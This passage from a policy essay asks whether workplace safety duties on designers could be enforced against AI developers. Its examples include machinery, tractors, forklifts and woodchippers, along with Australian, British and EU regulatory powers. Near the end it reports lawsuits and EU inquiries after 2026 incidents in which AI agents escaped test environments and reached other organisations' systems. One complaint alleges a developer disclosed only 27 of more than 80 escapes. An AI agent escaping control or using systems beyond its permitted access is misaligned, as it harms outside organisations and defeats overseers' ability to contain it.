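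Firms that accepted responsibility for the safety of their machines, and saw good legal or economic reasons to act, tended to do better than the sample as a whole, while firms that did not accept responsibility tended to do worse. This is some evidence that a legal duty can influence a company that is never inspected. But Bluff's interviews cannot establish which came first, since a firm that is already good at safety may find it easier to accept responsibility.

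Commercial pressure could also override good intentions. Bluff found firms that said they had a moral obligation to protect people but gave priority to how well a machine worked and how easily it would sell. A crane and hoist manufacturer asked her "why bother?", complaining that nobody could protect everyone all the time and that a firm might try and still end up in trouble.

The study covered only machinery firms and is more than ten years old, so its results may not apply to AI developers. These developers employ many specialists and almost certainly know that regulators are interested in them. However, they are under at least as much pressure as machinery firms to make their products useful and easy to sell.

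Bluff did not think that weak regulation fully explained the firms' poor results. She later argued for training built around real design work, which fits her finding about how people in these firms learned. An AI regulator might do something similar by working through a developer's test results with the developer's engineers, instead of publishing another summary of section 22.

### General duties and specific rules

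Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations are a more detailed version of the designer's duty for one industry. First made in 1994 and rewritten in 2007 and 2015, they require the designers of buildings to reduce foreseeable risks to the people who will build, clean and maintain them. They also require the client to appoint someone to coordinate safety during design on larger projects. (The 2015 version applies this whenever there is more than one contractor.)

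The evidence on results is mixed. In 2003, researchers from Loughborough University and the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology studied 100 construction accidents for HSE. They judged that design changes could have helped prevent or lessen up to half of them. They also found that many designers were still failing to consider safety eight years after the regulations took effect.

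A later evaluation for HSE was more positive about the 2007 version and found that it had gone a long way towards its objectives, though the evaluation relied largely on the views of people in the industry. Deaths in British construction roughly halved in the decade after 2000. But HSE also ran site inspection campaigns during that decade, and many large contractors tightened their own rules, so the fall can't be attributed specifically to the designers' duties.

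The evidence for rollover frames on tractors is much clearer. Sweden required them on new tractors from 1959. Fatal rollovers there fell from about 17 a year per 100,000 tractors in the late 1950s to about 0.3 by 1990, by which time most tractors had a frame. This fall is far larger than the Australian one that Safe Work Australia reported in 2014, but it happened over a longer period and, as in Australia, there was no comparison group. Still, engineers understand how the frame saves lives, and deaths fell as more tractors had one, so the frames very probably account for most of the fall.

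Rules for new tractors do little to make old ones safer. In the late 1990s the state of Victoria offered farmers rebates for fitting rollover frames, and the share of tractors without one fell from about a quarter to under a tenth. Neither the general duty on designers nor the possibility of prosecution would have funded changes to a twenty-year-old tractor.

The tractor rules worked partly because an inspector, a dealer or a farmer can see at a glance whether a tractor has a frame. Designers didn't have to weigh risk against cost because the government had already decided, which was possible only because engineers knew the remedy. A general duty also covers faults that no rule addresses, such as an AI model's tendency to drop steps from long documents. Legislators can use the general duty until the remedy is known and then turn the remedy into a rule.

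Companies do not always follow specific rules either. In a conference paper on mining equipment, Casey (2007) cited a 1998 British study that found only 62% compliance with the European Union's rules on machinery design. Bluff considered the European system more developed than Australia's, but its rules were also a minor source of knowledge for the firms she studied.

The same problem can affect approval schemes. Bluff found in 2004 that regulators had stopped verifying designs themselves for the high-risk plant whose designs must be registered. At worst, they accepted the documents and issued a number. She proposed that a team including engineers and ergonomists should thoroughly audit a random sample of designs and publicise any that it refused. That would cost less than checking every design in detail, and companies would know that a regulator might examine theirs.

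### Neglect or quiet influence

There may be few cases because regulators have neglected the upstream duties, or because the duties work without prosecutions, by influencing technical standards, buyers' demands and inspectors' conversations with manufacturers.

Regulators have sometimes influenced design without prosecution. In Safe Work Australia's panel discussion *Designing Safe Machinery* (2015), Peter Dunphy of SafeWork NSW said the regulator's greatest successes had come from bringing designers, manufacturers and users together. It had done this for grain augers and woodchippers, through several rounds of trial and error.

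Bluff, another panelist, described a project on forklifts in Victoria. Research found that some forklifts could not brake adequately at the usual driving speeds and tended to tip over, though people had assumed that reckless drivers caused the accidents. The findings allowed the regulator to press for specific design changes. This is a good model for AI, because people may also be quick to blame the worker who trusted a bad answer.

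Buyers can influence designers too. Wes Wilkinson, an engineering consultant on the panel, described a hardwood mill that had imported automated equipment from Europe. The equipment lacked proper safety controls, and the controls it had did not comply with the Australian Standard. The mill developed better ones, including a way for workers to adjust the band saws from a control room instead of standing beside them. The remote adjustment system cost between $15,000 and $20,000 and paid for itself in four to eight days by saving time on each shift. The European supplier then adopted the mill's safety controls as standard for its equipment worldwide.

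Wilkinson was describing his own client's project, so he had reason to present it favourably. The story also partly supports the neglect explanation, because a supplier delivered equipment that fell short of the local standard and the buyer had to correct it. A small sawmill or a twelve-person repair company might not have had the money or expertise to do that.

Some manufacturers have improved their designs on their own initiative. Between 2006 and 2011, seven people in Australia died when elevating work platforms crushed them against roofs or beams. Safe Work Australia reported that some manufacturers were responding with protective frames, and with sensor bars that stop the platform if the operator is pushed against them.

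The evidence for neglect is stronger. Most of the firms in Bluff's study did not do well, which would be surprising if the duties were working quietly. Bluff also found that inspectors rarely sent notices to upstream firms, at least in the early 2000s.

The New South Wales list supports the same conclusion. In 14 of the accidents listed, the moving parts of a fixed machine or a woodchipper caught, cut or struck someone. The regulator secured a conviction for breach of an upstream duty in only one of these, the accident with the meat slicer. Some of the other manufacturers had probably done nothing wrong, because owners remove guards and neglect maintenance, and some may have been overseas or out of business. But the studies of deaths from badly designed equipment suggest that faulty design was probably a factor in more than one of the 14.

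Woodchippers are a good test case because regulators have tried both court action and cooperation to make them safer. The *Arbor Products* decision in 2001 made clear that suppliers had to make woodchippers inherently safe, and by 2015 SafeWork NSW had run its cooperative design project. In 2019 a woodchipper killed a worker in Sydney who was feeding branches into it by hand, and the court fined his employer just over $2 million, among the largest fines on the list. In 2021 another worker lost his legs after becoming entangled in a rope that was going into a chipper. The project did not end the accidents, but it may have improved newer models, since the summaries don't show how old either machine was or whether its design was at fault.

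Neglecting enforcement also harms the companies that comply. Bluff told the 2015 panel that some manufacturers had developed good safety features and then could not compete with rivals selling the same type of machine without them. These manufacturers saw no sign that the regulator was inspecting their rivals. Bluff wanted regulators to choose one type of machine, such as food-processing equipment, and deal with its designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and main customers together. A firm would then not lose orders by spending money on safety, because inspectors would ask its rivals to do the same.

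## Whether regulators could enforce the duty against model developers

Even if parliaments amended the model Act so that "plant" clearly covered hosted models, regulators would still have to enforce the duty against developers, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. Regulators have rarely used the upstream duties even against local suppliers. To prosecute a foreign developer over the technician's burn, SafeWork NSW would have to show that New South Wales law applies to the company, obtain records from abroad, and find someone who can interpret them.

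### A developer in another country

Section 11 of the model Act, headed "Extraterritorial application", is blank. In a note at the back, Safe Work Australia leaves each jurisdiction to write its own version. How far the duty extends overseas therefore depends mostly on general criminal law.

According to Mondaq's *Home and away*, a foreign company can commit an offence under the federal Act if its conduct happens partly in Australia, or if it acts abroad and the result occurs in Australia. New South Wales requires a "geographical nexus". An offence committed wholly outside the state meets this requirement if it has an effect inside the state (Conventus Law, 2015), such as a burn in a Sydney workshop.

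Under the federal Criminal Code, a foreign company that acted entirely abroad has a defence if the country where it acted has no corresponding offence. New South Wales has a similar limit, although a court there can still convict if the offence is a serious enough threat to the state. American federal safety law puts its duties on employers, so a Californian developer could argue that no corresponding offence exists.

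A New South Wales prosecutor's best reply would be that the offence happened partly in the state. That argument works for a Category 2 offence, because the technician was exposed to the risk in the workshop, but it works less well for Category 3, which doesn't require exposure.

Collecting a fine would be harder than imposing one. American courts do not collect other countries' criminal fines, and the Swedish firms in the Ramsgate walkway case never paid their fines. Google and Microsoft have Australian subsidiaries, but a subsidiary is a separate company and doesn't automatically owe its parent's fine. If a large developer paid, it would probably be to keep selling to Australian banks and government departments.

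An Australian regulator can hold an American technology company to an information notice, but in one case it took more than two years to settle whether the company had to answer. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent Twitter a legal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The Commissioner judged the answers incomplete and fined the company $610,500. Twitter had meanwhile merged into X Corp, a Nevada company, which argued that the notice did not bind it. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and an appeal failed in July 2025.

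### Who imports a hosted model

Legislators dealt with foreign manufacturers by putting duties on importers and suppliers. If a press made in Korea is unsafe, the regulator can prosecute the Brisbane company that imported it, so that company has a reason to choose its manufacturers carefully.

The model Act defines "import" as bringing something into the jurisdiction from outside Australia. With a hosted model, only questions and answers cross the border. Because the model never leaves the developer's servers, a regulator could not convincingly argue that the software firm imports it by building a product on it, or that the repair company does so by subscribing to that product. The supplier's duty doesn't help either, since it depends on the customer taking possession.

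The rule works better for a model with published weights, because a firm that downloads them brings a copy into Australia. It works best when the model is inside a machine, because the importer of the packaging machine also imports its controller.

Even if a court stretched "import" to cover hosted access, the duty would fall on the wrong company. The importer of a press is often an established distributor that can refuse a bad product or demand changes, but the software firm in the example has five staff and no influence over a developer with thousands of customers. Britain's rule would be harsher still. It makes an importer responsible for what the foreign manufacturer did, so the firm could be held responsible for training decisions that it could neither see nor change.

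Cloud companies would be better candidates. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from data centres in Australia. If they copy a model's weights to a server in Sydney, they have brought something into the country. They also have the staff to test the model and the bargaining power to question its developer. But the developer could avoid this by serving Australian customers from Singapore or Oregon.

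Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keep copies for ten years, and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative thinks the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

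Unlike an importer, the representative is not responsible for the product's safety, and the Commission's fines apply to the developer. The software firm would therefore not be responsible for a model it didn't make. Australia could copy this rule without deciding who imports a model, though a developer with no interest in the Australian market could ignore it.

### What an inspector would need

An inspector investigating the burn would start with the software firm's log. A good log would contain the technician's question, the firm's standing instructions, the manual pages the product retrieved, the model's answer, and the name and date of the model version. If the safety chapter never reached the model, the inspector would focus on the software firm. If the model received the chapter but left out the step, the inspector would need the developer's records.

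An inspector would have difficulty reproducing the fault, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the same question may get a complete procedure next time. If the model omits the isolation step once in 2,000 procedures, an inspector who asked the question 100 times would have less than a 5% chance of seeing the omission. The inspector would need to ask it thousands of times, using the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

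The inspector would do better to ask what tests the company ran for missing steps, when it ran them and what it found.

Blycha and colleagues warn that courts' existing processes are inadequate for tracing evidence from an AI agent's act to the person who should be liable for it. This is a serious problem for lawsuits about agents that act across several companies, but less so under a designer's duty, because the model's developer is known and the prosecutor is examining that company's own conduct.

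Section 155 of the model Act gives regulators a fairly strong power to get those records. A regulator can demand information or documents in writing from anyone it reasonably believes has them. It doesn't have to suspect an offence, since the power also covers material that would help it monitor compliance. It can serve the notice on someone outside the state and demand documents held outside the state. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of Australian companies in other states, but the wording doesn't exclude companies in California.

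Employees cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate them, though a court generally cannot use an individual's answer against that individual. Confidential legal advice stays protected, and a developer that sent its safety reviews through its lawyers might try to claim the same protection for those reviews.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The table compares the Commission's powers with those of an Australian safety regulator.

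| Power | Regulator under the model Act | European Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and answers | Yes, including for routine monitoring | Yes |
| Test the model | At a workplace an inspector has entered, or as an ordinary customer | Yes, with its own access, which can include source code |
| Require changes | Improvement notice, with a deadline | Can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
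| Maximum fine for a company that refuses information | $70,000, adjusted for inflation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. Such a company might well pay an Australian fine of about $70,000 rather than hand over embarrassing test results. If a government wanted safety regulators to investigate developers, raising that penalty would be one of the easiest improvements it could make. An Australian court can also convict individual executives of safety offences, which the Commission can't do, but an executive in San Francisco could avoid trial by not travelling to Australia.

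### Staff and expertise

HSE says that it is building its AI capability across its specialist and scientific teams, and that an internal group shares knowledge between them. It has researched how AI affects safety at major hazard sites, such as chemical plants, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. But it does not say how many of its staff know how to test a model.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but fewer people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about seven for each of the roughly five frontier companies, not counting others that publish models in Europe. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the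 Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

The AI Office can also draw on a panel of independent scientists, which first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

A regulator would need independence as well as skill. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand access, so it tests models by agreement with their developers. It has to stay on good terms with them, because a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. HSE and the Australian regulators can legally require companies to hand over documents.

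The model Act makes it fairly easy to bring AI testers into workplace inspections. An inspector can take an assistant into a workplace, and a regulator can appoint inspectors from the public service or from any other class of people the regulations name. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, and a state could appoint some of the institute's testers as inspectors without creating a new agency.

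Safety regulators may need less outside help with ordinary workplace faults than they expect. An electrician can check whether a repair procedure begins with isolating the power without machine learning expertise, and regulators already employ people who can do this work. At five minutes each, 6,000 procedures would take one person about 500 hours, or roughly 13 weeks, and a simple program could do most of the sorting first. Regulators would need outside specialists to judge whether a developer could reasonably have trained the model differently.

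### California's case against OpenAI

Two governments are already trying to hold developers to account for poor safeguards. Both cases followed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His main allegations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), are that OpenAI ignored warning signs, did not monitor its experiments properly, and misled the public about its safety practices.

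Bonta relies on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a much larger figure, but the orders probably matter more than the money.

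OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The case is at its first stage, and Bonta has not yet had to prove his claims.

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but told the public about only 27 of these cases. If that is right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, which is important for a safety duty whatever the court decides. California has no specialist AI regulator, but Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued less than seven weeks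 later.

The case could show whether a court will order a developer to change how it tests models when nobody has been physically injured. Such an order would be close to an improvement notice. The case won't show whether a preventive duty makes models safer, because California acted after the event and much of its complaint is about what OpenAI told the public. A developer that described poor safeguards honestly would avoid that part of the case but would still breach a designer's duty. If the two sides settle, the court may not rule on nuisance.

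Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That lawsuit concerns a product people use, so it is a little closer to the technician's case, but it too relies heavily on allegations of deception.

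### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. In August it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. A safety inspector would want to ask much the same questions.

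On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a possible defence in Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the agents reached real companies by accident and nobody had planned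 a real-world test, which weakens this argument.

Safety law has no exemption for research, so the general duty not to put other people at risk applies to training and testing from the first day. But that duty protects only health and safety. An agent that copied data from another company's servers would not breach it unless someone's health depended on those servers, as it might in a hospital. A workplace duty would therefore not cover most of the incidents that persuaded governments to act.

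If the investigations go ahead, they will show whether a regulator can get complete records from a foreign developer and whether large fines make the developer answer faster. Australian and British officials could learn a lot from the results, even though the legal duties differ.

### Which regulator should do it

The existing safety regulators are the obvious choice to enforce the duty because they know workplaces, have powers of entry, and hear about injuries, which businesses must report. But eight of them enforce versions of the model Act, and none has much reason to spend its budget on a Californian company whose model is used in all eight jurisdictions. If several did, the developer could face separate questions from each about the same test.

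A specialist AI regulator would avoid that duplication and could hire people who understand how models are trained. All three main bills in the US Congress would create one. But it would probably concentrate on catastrophic risk, as the institutes do now, and give low priority to errors such as a line omitted from a repair procedure. It would also deal with the same few powerful companies every week, and its staff might hope to work for them.

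Under the third arrangement, a specialist body would write the tests and safety regulators would enforce them through a code of practice. The model Act requires governments, unions and employers to be consulted on a code before a minister approves it, which is slow. But a code can adopt another organisation's document as it stands "from time to time", so the AI Safety Institute could update its tests as models change without a new round of approvals.

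This arrangement is the best of the three for Australia, provided one team handles the developers. The Act allows a regulator to appoint another jurisdiction's inspectors as its own, so the same few people could hold appointments in all eight jurisdictions and send a developer one set of questions. State inspectors would continue to deal with software firms and repair companies. The arrangement could still fail if the institute wrote good tests but nobody had the money to prosecute a company that didn't run them.

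Britain is closer to this arrangement than it may appear, because HSE and the AI Security Institute already work together and HSE's planned guidance on AI could refer to the institute's tests. HSE also plans to consult on the rules for reporting workplace injuries, including what people want from a digital reporting service. A digital form could ask whether the injured person was following instructions from an AI product, and which one. At present a regulator could receive ten reports like the technician's from ten towns and have no way of knowing that the same model gave the instructions in every case.
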